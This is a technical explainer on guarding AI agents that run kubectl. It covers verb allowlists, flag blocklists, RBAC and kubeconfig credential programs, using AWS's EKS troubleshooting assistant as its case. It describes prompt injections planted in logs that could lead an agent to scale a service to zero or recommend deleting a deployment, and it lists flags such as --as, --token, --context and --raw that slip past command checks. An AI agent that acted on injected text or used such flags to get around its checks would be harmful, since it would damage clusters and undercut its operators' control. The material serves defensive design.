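# Verb allowlists and flag blocklists for AI agents that run infrastructure commands

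## How an agent's command is checked before it runs

An infrastructure agent is a program in which a language model operates live computer systems by writing the same commands that human operators type, such as `kubectl` for Kubernetes clusters, `aws` and `gcloud` for Amazon's and Google's clouds, and `terraform` for building infrastructure from configuration files. After an alert, the agent can read the logs of a failing service, conclude that too few copies are running and start more, but the same access often lets it delete the service.

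People who deploy these agents can limit them with command checks or server-side permissions. A *command check* is software between the agent and the shell or tool. It inspects a proposed command and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. With *server-side permissions*, the service that receives a request allows only what the caller's identity is permitted to do, whatever program sent the request. A command check is usually easier to add because it doesn't require cooperation from whoever administers the cluster or cloud account. How much it protects depends on the information available to it and on why the agent wrote the command.

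### From a request to a running command

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The agent receives a goal, reasons over its context (the text available to the model), picks a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. Because the agent picks tools and arguments at run time, nobody can list its commands in advance. Each result goes back into the context, so whatever a tool returns can influence the next command. An agent that keeps a memory between sessions can carry that influence into later tasks.

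The model requests operations but does not run them itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations, the model emits a structured request for one, ordinary code performs it, and the result enters the conversation. For a tool such as `bash`, which passes a line of text to the shell, Anthropic's account of client tools explains that this code runs in the developer's own application. The application therefore always has the complete command before running it, and the command check happens at that point.

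A command that passes the check runs with somebody's credentials. By default, `kubectl` looks for a configuration file in the home directory of whoever runs it, according to the Kubernetes overview of the tool. An agent on an engineer's laptop will therefore usually act as that engineer, with all of the engineer's permissions. The model doesn't need the password or token, because `kubectl` attaches it.

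### The parts of a command

Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications across many machines. A *cluster* consists of a set of worker machines and a control plane that manages them, and the *API server* is the front end of that control plane, as Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* sets out. `kubectl` works by sending it requests. Kubernetes' *Glossary* supplies the remaining terms:

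- A *pod* is a set of running containers and the smallest object in the system.
- A *deployment* manages an application that runs as several identical pods, or replicas.
- A *namespace* groups objects within a cluster, so that a payments team and a search team can each have their own.
- A *service account* is an identity for software. When a program inside a pod contacts the API server, the server authenticates it as that pod's service account. If the pod's author names no account, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default one.

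Here is a command that an agent might propose:

`kubectl scale deployment checkout --replicas=3 --namespace=prod-payments`

| Part | In this command | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Program | `kubectl` | The tool that talks to the API server |
| Verb | `scale` | Change the number of replicas |
| Resource | `deployment checkout` | The type and name of the object |
| Flag and value | `--replicas=3` | The number of replicas to run |
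| Flag and value | `--namespace=prod-payments` | The group in which to find the object |

The same command can be written in several ways. `kubectl` accepts `pod`, `pods` and `po` for one resource type, and it accepts a type and name either as separate arguments or joined by a slash. A command check has to recognise every form that `kubectl` does, and errors in recognising them are a distinct class of flaw. The command line also doesn't always show what a command will change. `kubectl apply` usually takes its changes from a file, so a check that reads only the command line gets the file's name but not its contents.

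### Refusing by default and accepting by default

A common command check combines a *verb allowlist* with a *flag blocklist*. The allowlist names the only verbs the agent may use, and the check refuses everything else. The blocklist names the flags the agent may not use, and the check accepts every other flag. Write V for the listed verbs and B for the blocked flags. A command with verb v and set of flags F passes if

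v ∈ V and F ∩ B = ∅.

The check refuses any verb missing from the allowlist V and admits any flag missing from the blocklist B, so it blocks verbs that whoever wrote the lists didn't foresee but lets unforeseen flags through.

The Kubernetes overview lists 44 operations for `kubectl`, from `get` and `describe` to `drain` and `exec`, and anyone who can install a program on the machine can add more as plugins. The overview's example plugin adds the verb `hello`. An allowlist that contains `get`, `describe` and `logs` refuses `kubectl hello` even if its author never knew that plugins existed, whereas a list of forbidden verbs would have let it run.

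Unlike verbs, flags are accepted unless they are blocked. Suppose the person writing the blocklist reads the tool's manual, finds five dangerous flags and blocks them. The check will still accept a sixth that they overlooked, and a seventh as soon as a new release of the tool adds it. The verb allowlist does little to help, because allowing a verb also allows every unblocked flag that works with it.

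Missing entries in an allowlist tend to get fixed through ordinary use, because a legitimate command fails and the person waiting for the result complains. A missing entry in a blocklist doesn't make any command fail, so it may go unnoticed until an audit or until a command uses the missing flag to do damage.

Flags probably have a blocklist instead of an allowlist because a blocklist is more convenient. `kubectl get` alone has flags for output format, sorting, filtering and watching for updates, and anyone diagnosing a fault uses many of them. Somebody would have to list all of these for each verb in an allowlist and keep it up to date.

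Neither list covers the values given to flags. Scaling commands with `--replicas=3` and `--replicas=0` use the same verb and flag, but the one with zero shuts down the checkout service. Podala Narasimha likewise calls lists of permitted tools "necessary but insufficient", because the harm in scaling a deployment to zero comes from the argument. The paper proposes a policy engine, software that evaluates rules over the tool's name and arguments together. One sample rule denies any scaling call with a replica count of zero.

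### What the API server receives

The most relevant server-side permissions here are those in Kubernetes' *role-based access control* (RBAC). A role lists the verbs permitted on particular resources, and a binding gives that role to a user, a group or a service account. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* shows a role that permits `get`, `watch` and `list` on pods, and a binding that gives it to a user called Jane in one namespace. With that role alone, Jane can read pods in that namespace but can't change anything.

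RBAC is itself an allowlist. Its roles only add permissions, and Kubernetes' *Authorization* states that "access is denied by default". An administrator can undo this advantage by writing a wildcard into a role, which then, like a blocklist, allows resource types and verbs that did not exist when it was written.

A verb in a role names a kind of API request, and one `kubectl` verb can produce several kinds. `kubectl get pods` sends a `list` request, but asking for a single pod by name sends a `get`. `kubectl describe node` retrieves the node, the pods running on it and its events. The three reading verbs, `get`, `list` and `watch`, can all return an object's full contents, so permission to `list` secrets (the objects that hold passwords and keys) is also permission to read them.

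This example follows the `scale` command from start to finish. In this example, the agent runs in a pod under its own service account, and its allowlist contains `get`, `describe`, `logs` and `scale`. The server's steps are based on the Kubernetes description of how a request reaches the API.

1. An engineer asks why checkout is slow. The agent reads some logs, decides that the service needs three replicas, and emits a request to the `bash` tool that contains the command line.
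2. The application hands the line to the command check. At this stage the command is a string of characters. The check splits it up, finds `scale` on the allowlist and neither flag on the blocklist, and lets it pass.
3. The application starts `kubectl`, which interprets the line for itself, attaches the service account's token and sends an HTTP request over an encrypted connection.
4. The API server *authenticates* the request, which means that it works out from the token which user is calling. If it cannot, it rejects the request with status code 401.
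5. The server *authorizes* the request. It compares the user, the user's groups, the request verb, the resource and the namespace with the roles in force. If no role permits the combination, it answers with status code 403.
6. Because this request changes something, *admission policies* then examine its content, including the new number of replicas. A single rejection ends the matter. Requests that merely read an object skip this step.
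7. The server validates and stores the change. `kubectl` prints a confirmation, and the application returns that text to the model.

The command check examines the command's text at step 2. RBAC examines an authenticated request at step 5, after `kubectl` has interpreted that text, so its refusals describe the request. Kubernetes (2017) reproduces this error message: "User "dave" cannot list deployments.extensions in the namespace "prod"." The message names a user, a request verb, a resource and a namespace, but doesn't mention the command line. An agent receives it as another result in its loop and may well try a different command next, but RBAC will refuse any command that leads to the same request under the same identity.

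The main advantage of deciding at the server is that `kubectl`, programming libraries and hand-written HTTP requests all pass through the same stages. A check on `kubectl` command lines can't stop a script that contacts the API server directly with the same token, so another control would have to. An administrator can also use `kubectl auth can-i` to check ahead of time whether an identity may perform an action and, with the right privileges, can run this check on behalf of the agent's service account.

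The API server's checks also have gaps. If the agent uses an engineer's credentials, the server cannot distinguish the agent from the engineer. It has no access to the conversation, so its decision cannot depend on who asked for the change or why. Some commands never reach the server, so it cannot refuse them. For example, `kubectl config` edits configuration files on the local machine. Podala Narasimha therefore wants overlapping rules at the tool boundary and the API server. The tool boundary can stop a bad call earlier and with more context, and the API server's rules still apply if someone steals a token and bypasses the boundary.

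### A mistaken agent and an injected instruction

A harmful command can arise in two quite different ways, and a control may handle only one of them well.

The agent may make a mistake, such as misreading a log, inventing a resource name, or getting caught in a feedback loop. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that worsens an incident by repeatedly restarting a deployment whose failures come from a downstream database. The paper rates runaway loops as the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary, but it offers no measurements to support this. A verb allowlist or a role that permits restarts will permit every restart in such a loop.

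Alternatively, the agent may follow an *injected instruction*, which is text that someone planted in material the agent reads and that the agent treats as if its user had written it. An attacker who controls one application in a cluster can make it log an instruction to scale checkout to zero. If the agent reads that log while investigating an alert, it may carry out the instruction with its own credentials. The attacker doesn't need an account on the cluster, only control of that application.

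The distinction changes how one should score a control. Let A be the set of commands that get past every control, and let L(c) be the damage that command c would do. For a mistaken agent, the sensible measure is expected damage,

Σ p(c) · L(c), summed over the commands c in A,

where p(c) is the probability that the agent issues c. For an attacker who can choose the command, the measure is the maximum of L(c) over A.

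Suppose two commands in A would delete the same deployment, and an agent that makes this mistake writes the familiar one 99 times out of 100. Blocking the familiar command removes 99% of the expected damage from this mistake, at least if the agent doesn't try the other command after being refused. The maximum possible damage is unchanged, because the other command can still delete the deployment. An incomplete blocklist can therefore greatly reduce the damage from mistakes while doing very little to stop an attacker.

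All of this assumes that the attacker can choose the agent's commands. Podala Narasimha explicitly assumes that once an injection succeeds, the adversary can "fully control the agent's subsequent tool choices and arguments". The corresponding test for any control is whether it still holds when the attacker can pick any command the agent could issue.

This assumption is pessimistic, since injections can fail or only partly steer an agent, and the paper reports no attack success rates of its own. The argument for it is that training, system prompts and input filters only lower the odds of a hijack, and an attacker can look for cases where they fail. Under this assumption, the attacker controls the agent and can do whatever its credentials allow, but the control plane, identity provider and policy engines remain trustworthy. If no role lets the agent's service account delete a deployment, either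 directly or through a more powerful identity, an attacker who controls the agent can't use it to delete one either.

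## Amazon's Kubernetes troubleshooting assistant and its read-only verbs

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published *Architecting conversational observability for cloud applications*, which describes a chatbot that helps engineers find out why something in a Kubernetes cluster has failed. A language model writes `kubectl` commands, and a program inside the cluster, which AWS calls the troubleshooting assistant, runs only those whose verbs are on an allowlist of read-only verbs. It runs them under a service account that can only read. The cluster runs on Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), for which AWS operates the control plane.

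The model uses stored records as well as live commands. Fluent Bit, a log forwarder, streams application logs, cluster events and the logs of each machine's Kubernetes software out of the cluster. AWS services then clean up this text and convert it into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. OpenSearch, a search database, stores the embeddings so the chatbot can find records that resemble a question.

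### From a question to a diagnosis

AWS sets out the process in seven steps:

1. An engineer types a question, such as "My pod is stuck in pending state. Investigate."
2. The chatbot sends the question to Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, which turns it into an embedding.
3. The chatbot uses that embedding to fetch similar records from OpenSearch.
4. It puts the question and the records into one prompt. The model replies with a list of `kubectl` commands.
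5. The chatbot forwards the commands to the assistant, which runs them under its read-only service account and returns the output.
6. The chatbot gives the output to the model, which either asks for more commands or decides that it has enough.
7. The chatbot sends the model a last prompt with everything gathered so far, and passes the resulting diagnosis and advice to the engineer.

No person reviews the commands between steps 4 and 5, so the allowlist and the service account must block any unsuitable ones. The loop in steps 5 and 6 runs until the model ends it. sysdesign-wiki's *Architecting conversational observability for cloud applications* (2025), a summary of the post, notes that AWS gives no maximum number of rounds and no results from testing the assistant.

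Some Amazon agents of this kind can make changes. In a demonstration from a related AWS guide to troubleshooting EKS, an agent rewrites several deployments and a ConfigMap (an object that holds an application's settings). AWS tells customers not to use that guide's sample code in production accounts. At Amazon's re:Invent conference, one of the post's four authors also presented an agent that repairs faults. The presenters asked whether letting it change a production cluster was too dangerous and answered "Of course it is," according to Kazuya's automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

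### Checking the verb

AWS says that the assistant "executes a set of allowlisted, read-only kubectl commands" but doesn't print the list. The list should be in the code of AWS's example repository, `sample-eks-troubleshooting-rag-chatbot`, but that code was not available to check, so this report does not establish which verbs it allows, how it matches them or whether it inspects flags. sysdesign-wiki gives `get`, `describe`, `logs` and events as the general pattern, but also notes that AWS's post doesn't disclose the list.

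Other people's code gives an idea of how such a check can look. *Building an Intelligent EKS Troubleshooting Assistant*, a separate project with a very similar design, splits the command at its spaces and compares the second word with `get`, `describe` and `logs`. In pseudocode:

```
ALLOWED = {get, describe, logs}

check(command):
    words = split command at spaces
    if words[0] is not "kubectl":  refuse
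    if words[1] is in ALLOWED:     run
    otherwise:                     refuse
```

The assistant's verb allowlist correctly permits three plain reads (`get pods`, `describe pod` and `logs`) and refuses a deletion. It works less well for `rollout` and `config`, because the word after each of them determines what the command does. Kubernetes lists six subcommands for `rollout`: `status` and `history` only report information, while `restart`, `undo`, `pause` and `resume` change the deployment.

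Someone diagnosing a failed update will want to run `rollout status`. Adding the word `rollout` to the allowlist permits that command, but it also permits `rollout restart`. The table shows the outcome for eight commands, including a read-only form and a modifying form of both `rollout` and `config`.

| Command after `kubectl` | Effect | Original list | List with `rollout` and `config` added | List of full subcommands |
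|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get pods` | Lists pods | Run | Run | Run |
| `describe pod checkout-1` | Shows a pod in detail | Run | Run | Run |
| `logs checkout-1` | Prints a pod's logs | Run | Run | Run |
| `delete deployment checkout` | Deletes the application | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `rollout status deployment/checkout` | Reports an update's progress | Refuse | Run | Run |
| `rollout restart deployment/checkout` | Replaces the running pods | Refuse | Run | Refuse |
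| `config view` | Prints local settings | Refuse | Run | Run |
| `config use-context staging` | Changes where later commands go | Refuse | Run | Refuse |

An allowlist of single words has to either refuse a useful command or admit a harmful one. *How to Build a Kubernetes Troubleshooting AI Agent with LangChain and kubectl*, a tutorial by the training company KodeKloud, has an allowlist of `get`, `describe`, `logs`, `top` and `events`, so the agent's reading tools can't run `rollout history`. The tutorial does give the model a tool named `get_rollout_history`, but that tool runs `get deployment`, which returns the deployment's current state instead of its past revisions. The agent therefore lacks the most direct source for working out which release broke a service.

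### Listing the full subcommand

The better unit to list is the full subcommand, meaning all the words that select what `kubectl` will do. For `get pods` this is just `get`, since `pods` is the resource. For `rollout status` it is both words. The check therefore needs to know which verbs have subcommands:

```
READS  = {get, describe, logs, rollout status,
          rollout history, config view}
GROUPS = {rollout, config}

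check(command):
    words = split command at spaces
    if words[0] is not "kubectl":  refuse
    name = words[1]
    if name is in GROUPS:          name = words[1] + " " + words[2]
    if name is in READS:           run
    otherwise:                     refuse
```

The check refuses the command if a word is missing, or if the author forgets to put `rollout` in `GROUPS`, because `rollout` alone isn't in `READS`. It also refuses any new subcommand under `rollout` until somebody adds it. Listing only the first word would lose this default refusal for every verb that has subcommands.

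Both versions expect the verb immediately after `kubectl`, so they reject a read-only command that puts a flag such as `--namespace` first. The model can reorder the command and try again. A check that skips leading flags must know which ones take a value, or it may mistake a value for the verb. Neither version inspects flags after the subcommand. The assistant also needs to run `kubectl` with exactly the arguments it checked, because if it passes the original line to a shell, the shell may interpret characters that the check ignored.

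The two mixed verbs differ in what happens when the check wrongly allows a command. KodeKloud notes that `rollout restart` and `rollout undo` need the `patch` permission, which a read-only service account lacks. If AWS had put `rollout` on its list as a single word, the API server would still have refused a restart from such an account.

RBAC can't block `config use-context`, because the command never reaches the API server. It changes only `kubectl`'s local files, as Kubernetes' *kubectl config* describes. A *context* is a named combination of cluster, user and namespace. On a laptop that holds contexts for both staging and production, a single allowed `use-context` can send all the agent's later commands to a different cluster, possibly under a more powerful identity. RBAC will then apply that identity's permissions to those commands. The danger is smaller for Amazon's assistant, which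 runs in a pod with its own service account and doesn't need a file of multiple contexts.

### The harm that reading can do

Even if the allowlist is perfect and the assistant never changes anything, it can still disclose sensitive data, run up costs and pass on instructions that an attacker has planted.

Read-only commands can expose credentials without reading a Kubernetes Secret. EKS Workshop's *Advanced troubleshooting*, a training exercise, uses `get` to print a shopping-cart service's ConfigMap, and the output includes fields for an AWS access key and its secret key. The values are placeholders, but a real application configured this way would show its real keys. `describe pod` also prints any passwords typed directly into the pod definition as environment variables. Logs can contain customer data, and Amazon seems to regard them as sensitive, since its tool server for EKS requires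 a special option for sensitive data before an agent can read pod logs, according to PolicyLayer's *get_pod_logs*.

Whatever the assistant reads goes to the model and may then go to the engineer's chat. Any engineer who can use the chatbot can therefore ask for anything the service account can read, even from namespaces they can't access themselves. The API server can't distinguish between engineers because all their questions reach it as requests from one account.

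The model may also read more than the question requires. *Building an Intelligent EKS Troubleshooting Assistant* includes a log in which a user asks why one pod is failing. The model proposes four commands, all of which pass a read-only allowlist, but only one concerns that pod. The others fetch information about a different pod, a service and that service's network endpoints.

Reading also costs money and can strain the systems being read. Mezmo, which sells monitoring software, warns in *What an AI SRE agent actually finds* that a single request to list available metrics can return more than 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that model providers charge for. In its demonstration, one question led to sixteen tool calls in under ten seconds, and in an earlier query the provider's rate limit cut off half the investigation. Mezmo limits each tool result to 8,000 characters. KodeKloud keeps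 the first 6,000 characters of a command's output and stops any command after 20 seconds.

KodeKloud's wrapper collects all of a command's output before shortening it, so the model has less to read but the API server still does the full work of a large query. The 20-second limit caps how long each command runs, but the agent can issue another immediately. RBAC does little to reduce this load because it doesn't limit how often an account can list pods. KodeKloud suggests limiting the number of steps per investigation, which would also give Amazon's loop the maximum it lacks.

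Injected instructions can reach Amazon's model through the stored records at step 3 or the live output at step 5. Once a planted log line enters OpenSearch, it stays there and may be retrieved days later when someone asks a similar question. Because the assistant can run only read commands, an attacker can't make it delete anything, but can steer what it reads and what it tells the engineer.

AWS doesn't discuss the risk that the assistant's advice could itself be harmful. Suppose an attacker who controls a search service makes it log a false explanation for an outage, along with a "remedy" that deletes the payments deployment. If the model is misled by the log, the assistant will recommend the deletion to an engineer who is under pressure and may well have permission to carry it out. Neither the assistant's allowlist nor its service account restricts the commands that the engineer runs.

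### What Amazon's precautions cover

AWS recommends removing sensitive information from application logs before turning them into embeddings, which protects the copy in OpenSearch. But in step 5, the assistant can run `kubectl logs` and send the output to the model, and AWS describes no cleaning at that point. A password removed from the stored log can therefore still reach the model from the live one. Removing sensitive data can also leave planted instructions in the logs, since such instructions needn't contain anything confidential.

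Limiting the service account to specific namespaces keeps the assistant from reading other teams' pods and logs, and rules out live queries across the whole cluster. It doesn't protect sensitive data within the permitted namespaces or restrict what the assistant retrieves from OpenSearch, which the cluster's RBAC doesn't cover. If Fluent Bit collects logs from every namespace, the assistant can retrieve records that the service account can't read, unless someone restricts the collection or the search.

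For minimal RBAC, AWS advises allowing users to view only pods, services, events and logs. This excludes ConfigMaps as well as Secrets, so the API server would reject the EKS Workshop command. KodeKloud's role excludes Secrets but permits ConfigMaps. Passwords in pod definitions and logs remain readable under either role.

AWS advises validating user inputs to guard against prompt injection. This covers what the engineer types at step 1, but not instructions that an attacker plants in a log. KodeKloud instructs the model in the system prompt to treat log text as untrusted data, but this relies on the model to obey.

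### What the list adds to a read-only account

If the service account really can't change anything, the allowlist might look redundant. It does have some uses, though they are modest.

A verb allowlist blocks a disallowed command before `kubectl` starts and can give the model a specific reason. The error message from KodeKloud's wrapper identifies the blocked verb, whereas a refusal from the API server comes back as a failed command, like any other failure. A clear reason may make the model less likely to waste rounds on variations of the same command.

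The list also makes a better record of refused commands possible. The API server can log a refused request, but it will attribute the request to the assistant's account. The chatbot has the engineer's question, the retrieved records and the exact command. If an assistant meant only for diagnosis proposes a deletion, somebody should check what it had just read, and only the chatbot has that information. The assistant must log its own refusals, because a command stopped by the list never appears in the API server's log.

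A wrapper's protection is probably most valuable when the agent's role is broader than anyone intended. In KodeKloud's example, the wrapper allows three namespaces but the role covers the whole cluster, so only the wrapper keeps the agent out of the others. The wrapper also blocks any argument that begins with "secret", so it would wrongly block a request for the logs of a harmless pod called `secret-rotator`.

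KodeKloud's tutorial contradicts itself about the wrapper. It calls the wrapper "the security boundary that everything else rests on", but later says, "Application code is not a security boundary. RBAC is." The later statement is correct. The tutorial's tools for restarting and rolling back a deployment call `kubectl` directly, bypassing the wrapper. They are supposed to run under a separate identity that can patch deployments, but the printed code doesn't select one. A reader who copies the code will find that restarts fail under the read-only account, and the easy fix is to give that account the `patch` permission. The investigating agent would then have permission to change deployments, and only the wrapper and the choice of tools would keep its reading commands read-only.

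An administrator can find such a gap by testing the service account's permissions without the allowlist. KodeKloud recommends running `kubectl auth can-i` as the service account before writing the agent's code, to confirm that the account cannot delete pods. The same test for patching deployments would show whether the account could make the repair described above.

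## kubectl flags that change identity, target or effect

A check on full subcommands can distinguish `rollout status` from `rollout restart`, but it accepts `get pods` with any flags. Some of those flags send the request as a different user or to a different cluster. The Kubernetes reference page for `kubectl` lists 35 global flags, not counting those specific to individual verbs. At least twelve of the 35 can change the identity used for a request.

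| What changes | Flags | Example after `kubectl` | What a flag blocklist does | What RBAC does regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | `--as`, `--token`, `--kubeconfig` | `get pods --as=dave` | Refuses the flags it names, but not ones added later | Refuses impersonation unless a role permits it; accepts any valid token |
| Target | `--context`, `--server`, `--all-namespaces` | `get pods --context=production` | Refuses every change of target, including useful ones | Applies the roles of whichever cluster receives the request |
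| Output | `-o`, `--raw` | `get secret db-user-pass -o yaml` | Hides some contents, but also removes useful formats | Treats every format as the same read |
| Effect | `--force`, `--grace-period`, `--cascade`, `--dry-run` | `delete pod checkout-1 --force` | Refuses risky options, but can't demand a missing one | Requires the same permission with or without the flag |

According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API server reviews only a fixed set of attributes when it authorizes a request, such as the user, the request verb and the namespace. A flag can therefore change RBAC's decision only by changing one of these attributes or by sending the request to another server. Output formats, grace periods and dry runs aren't among the attributes, so a role can't include rules about them.

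### Acting as another user

`--as` submits a request under another user's identity. Administrators use it with `kubectl auth can-i` to test somebody else's permissions. A flag blocklist can refuse `--as`, but RBAC already restricts it by requiring the caller's role to permit the `impersonate` verb on the target user, group or service account. Without that permission, the agent gets a 403 error for `get pods --as=dave`, even if both the agent and Dave may list pods.

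A blocklist of impersonation flags needs updating when kubectl adds new ones. Kubernetes' *kubectl* lists `--as`, `--as-group` and `--as-uid` in its 1.34 edition. The 1.35 edition also lists `--as-user-extra`, which supplies additional data about the impersonated user. A blocklist written for 1.34 would let the new flag through, but this is probably harmless because the additional data accompanies a username, and the list already blocks `--as`.

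RBAC gives less protection against `--token`, because the server accepts a valid token even if the agent found it in a log. According to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, the server also authenticates any client that presents a valid client certificate signed by the cluster's certificate authority. A blocklist therefore has to name every flag that supplies a credential, including `--kubeconfig`, which reads credentials from a file.

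### Sending the request elsewhere

Blocking `config use-context` does little good if the check allows `--context`, which makes the same switch for a single command, including any change of identity.

`--server` replaces the address `kubectl` sends the request to. If the address belongs to another machine, the cluster's roles don't apply to the request, and `kubectl` may present its credentials to that machine.

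Adding `--namespace=payments` to each command doesn't confine an agent that can also use `--all-namespaces`. With that flag, `kubectl` ignores the namespace, even one given explicitly, according to the manual page that openSUSE distributes for the old version 1.17. RBAC still blocks the request if the agent's role is bound only in the payments namespace. If the role covers the whole cluster, the flag can also return a lot of data. The Kubernetes project estimates 10 to 20 megabytes for a list of all pods in a cluster with tens of thousands of them.

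### Two ways to display a Secret

Kubernetes' *Managing Secrets using kubectl* creates a Secret called `db-user-pass` and displays it in two ways. `kubectl describe secret db-user-pass` prints the entries' names and sizes (12 bytes for the password and 5 for the username). Requesting the data field with `kubectl get` prints both values in base64, which anyone can decode without a key. `get secret -o yaml` also prints the encoded values, according to IBM's guide to Kubernetes secrets.

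By default, `kubectl get` and `kubectl describe` don't show a Secret's contents, so that a password doesn't end up in a terminal log by accident. But with `describe`, `kubectl` hides the password only after the API server has sent it, because `kubectl` has to fetch the Secret to print the password's length. `describe` and `get -o yaml` both make a `get` request for the same object, so RBAC permits both or neither.

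The Kubernetes API server can return only an object's metadata, but the client requests this format in a header that the server doesn't check when it authorizes the request. An administrator therefore can't write a role that lets an agent read a Secret's metadata but not its values.

Blocking `-o` altogether would keep the values hidden from an agent that uses only `get` and `describe`, but it would also block `-o yaml` for deployments, which anyone diagnosing a misconfigured service will want. Blocking only the dangerous formats requires finding them all. The `--raw` flag takes the address of an API request in place of a resource type and name, so the check has no resource argument to compare with its rules. Kubernetes' *kubectl get* describes the flag's value as "Raw URI to request from the server." RBAC handles `--raw` correctly because the API server works out the verb and resource from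 the request itself.

The dependable protection is to give the agent a role without `get`, `list` or `watch` on Secrets. The agent then can't see the key names either, which help when a pod fails because someone misspelled one. An operator who needs the agent to see them can write a small tool that reads the Secret under a separate identity and returns only the names, so the agent never holds a credential that can fetch the values.

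### Options that change a write

Deleting a pod normally gives it time to shut down. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl delete*, `--force` immediately removes the object from the API and bypasses graceful deletion, which may cause inconsistency or data loss. `--grace-period` sets the shutdown time in seconds and can be zero only with `--force`. `--cascade` determines what happens to objects that depend on the deleted one. Its values in Kubernetes 1.35 are `background`, `foreground` and `orphan`. With the default, `background`, deleting a deployment also removes its pods, whereas `orphan` leaves them in place.

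RBAC requires the same `delete` permission in all these cases. A blocklist helps prevent mistakes here, because an agent may well use `--force` on a pod that won't shut down, and it rarely has a good reason to.

RBAC can control an option separately only if Kubernetes gives that option its own verb. Kubernetes has one for a rare kind of forced deletion, which removes objects that the server can no longer decrypt or decode. The caller needs both the `delete` and `unsafe-delete-ignore-read-errors` verbs. This feature is experimental and off by default. Ordinary `--force` has no verb of its own.

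### A dry run needs write permission

Adding `--dry-run=server` makes a write harmless. The API server runs the request through admission, validation and merging, then returns the object it would have stored without storing it. Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run has no other side effects, so the server fails the dry run if the real request would trigger an admission controller with side effects.

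A flag blocklist can't enforce a dry run, because the dangerous command is the one without the flag. The check has to require it:

```
if subcommand is in PREVIEWS:
    if value of --dry-run is "server" or "client":  run
    otherwise:                                      refuse
```

The check must compare the value because the flag also accepts `none`, which performs the real write.

Requiring the dry-run flag doesn't reduce the permissions that the agent needs. According to the Kubernetes documentation, "Authorization for dry-run and non-dry-run requests is identical." To preview a change to a deployment, the agent's account needs `patch` on deployments, which also lets it make the change. A read-only account gets a 403 error. `kubectl diff`, which reports how a file differs from the live cluster, probably fails for that account too, because *KEP-576* (2018), the Kubernetes design document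 for dry runs, notes that the diff feature relies on them. Someone writing a verb allowlist could easily class `diff` as a read and then find that the server refuses it.

With `--dry-run=client`, `kubectl` prints the object instead of sending it to the server. The agent doesn't need write permission for this, but the preview can't show whether the server would accept the change.

The other option is to grant the write permission and rely on the wrapper to require the dry-run flag. If the wrapper failed, the harm could then extend beyond one damaged deployment. Kubernetes warns that anyone who can create or edit workloads in a namespace may be able to read its Secrets or act through its other service accounts. An admission policy could in principle permit the agent's dry runs and refuse its real writes, since the data that admission webhooks receive includes a field, added by KEP-576, that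 identifies dry runs. For an agent that only diagnoses faults, it is probably better to let the engineer do the dry run.

### A program that runs before the request

The flag `--kubeconfig` can do more than change the identity. In January 2026, Kubernetes warned that `kubectl` can run arbitrary programs with the user's full privileges and without the user's knowledge, because a kubeconfig file can name a program that obtains credentials. Companies use this feature to connect `kubectl` to their own login systems. It works as follows:

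1. `kubectl` reads the kubeconfig and finds the entry for the user it should act as.
2. If that entry names a credential program, `kubectl` runs it on the local machine.
3. The program obtains a credential and returns it to `kubectl`.
4. `kubectl` attaches the credential and sends the request to the API server.

Steps 1 to 3 are the same for every verb. A verb allowlist will pass `get pods`, and RBAC will correctly allow or deny the request that arrives after step 4, but by then the program has run. It could have deleted files or copied passwords from the machine without contacting the cluster.

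The Kubernetes project is concerned about kubeconfigs that people download or generate automatically, since an attacker who compromises the generator can choose the program that kubectl runs. An infrastructure agent that works with repositories containing kubeconfigs adds another risk, because an injected instruction could direct it to use one of those kubeconfigs for a read that looks harmless.

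Version 1.35 added a restriction on these programs. Users set it in *kuberc*, a file of `kubectl` preferences that is separate from the kubeconfig. Kubernetes' *Kubectl user preferences (kuberc)* defines three policies:

- `AllowAll` lets any credential program run.
- `DenyAll` lets none run.
- `Allowlist` lets only the listed programs run.

If the user sets no policy, `kubectl` behaves as if the policy were `AllowAll`, which matches its behavior before version 1.35. In the mailing-list thread *Release Exception for KEP-3104* (2025), Monis Khan supported the change as "off by default behavior that fixes a long standing security issue". The default keeps existing logins working, but upgrading `kubectl` without setting a policy gives an agent no protection.

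The `kubectl` maintainers recommend `DenyAll`, which blocks credential programs, except where a managed Kubernetes provider needs one. A user who is unsure whether one is needed can set `DenyAll` and run an ordinary command. If `kubectl` needs a program, the error names it, and the user can decide whether to put it on an allowlist.

If a user selects `Allowlist` but leaves the list empty or misspells its name, `kubectl` refuses to run any credential program. Kubernetes' *KEP-3104* (2022), the design document for kuberc, explains that it does this because the list is a security control and a user could easily miss a warning at the top of a long output.

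### What the credential allowlist leaves open

The allowlist identifies a program by its name or full path. A full path is unambiguous, but `kubectl` resolves a bare name to the first match in the machine's `PATH`. In an example from Kubernetes, a machine has copies of `my-binary` in both `/usr/local/bin` and `/usr/bin`. If the allowlist contains only the name, it resolves to the copy in `/usr/local/bin`, and `kubectl` refuses a kubeconfig that specifies the copy in `/usr/bin`.

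Neither form checks the program's contents, so if an attacker replaces the file at an approved path, `kubectl` will run the replacement. Kubernetes suggests adding checksums, which would detect a changed file, or accepting only programs signed with trusted keys. The design document still describes both as possible later additions, although it was updated in September 2026 with a plan to declare kuberc stable in version 1.38.

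The kubeconfig also sets the program's arguments and environment variables, as the sample in Kubernetes' *KEP-541* shows, and the allowlist checks neither. This matters most when the approved program can do many things. If an administrator approves a cloud provider's command-line tool because it can issue login tokens, the kubeconfig may supply arguments or environment variables that make the tool do something else. A verb allowlist has a similar weakness when it approves `get` without restricting its flags.

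The policy is also a user preference, so whoever runs `kubectl` can change it. They can select a different kuberc file with a flag or an environment variable, or disable kuberc entirely. The default file is in the user's home directory, where an agent with general file access may be able to edit it. The kuberc setting covers only `kubectl`, so developers of other programs that use the same Kubernetes client library must set the policy in their own code.

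### Fixing values in the wrapper

Pinning works better than blocking for flags that select credentials and targets. The wrapper pins a flag by setting its value and rejecting any value the model supplies. Pinning `--context` sends every command to the intended cluster, whereas blocking it leaves `kubectl` using the current context, which another program or an earlier command may have changed.

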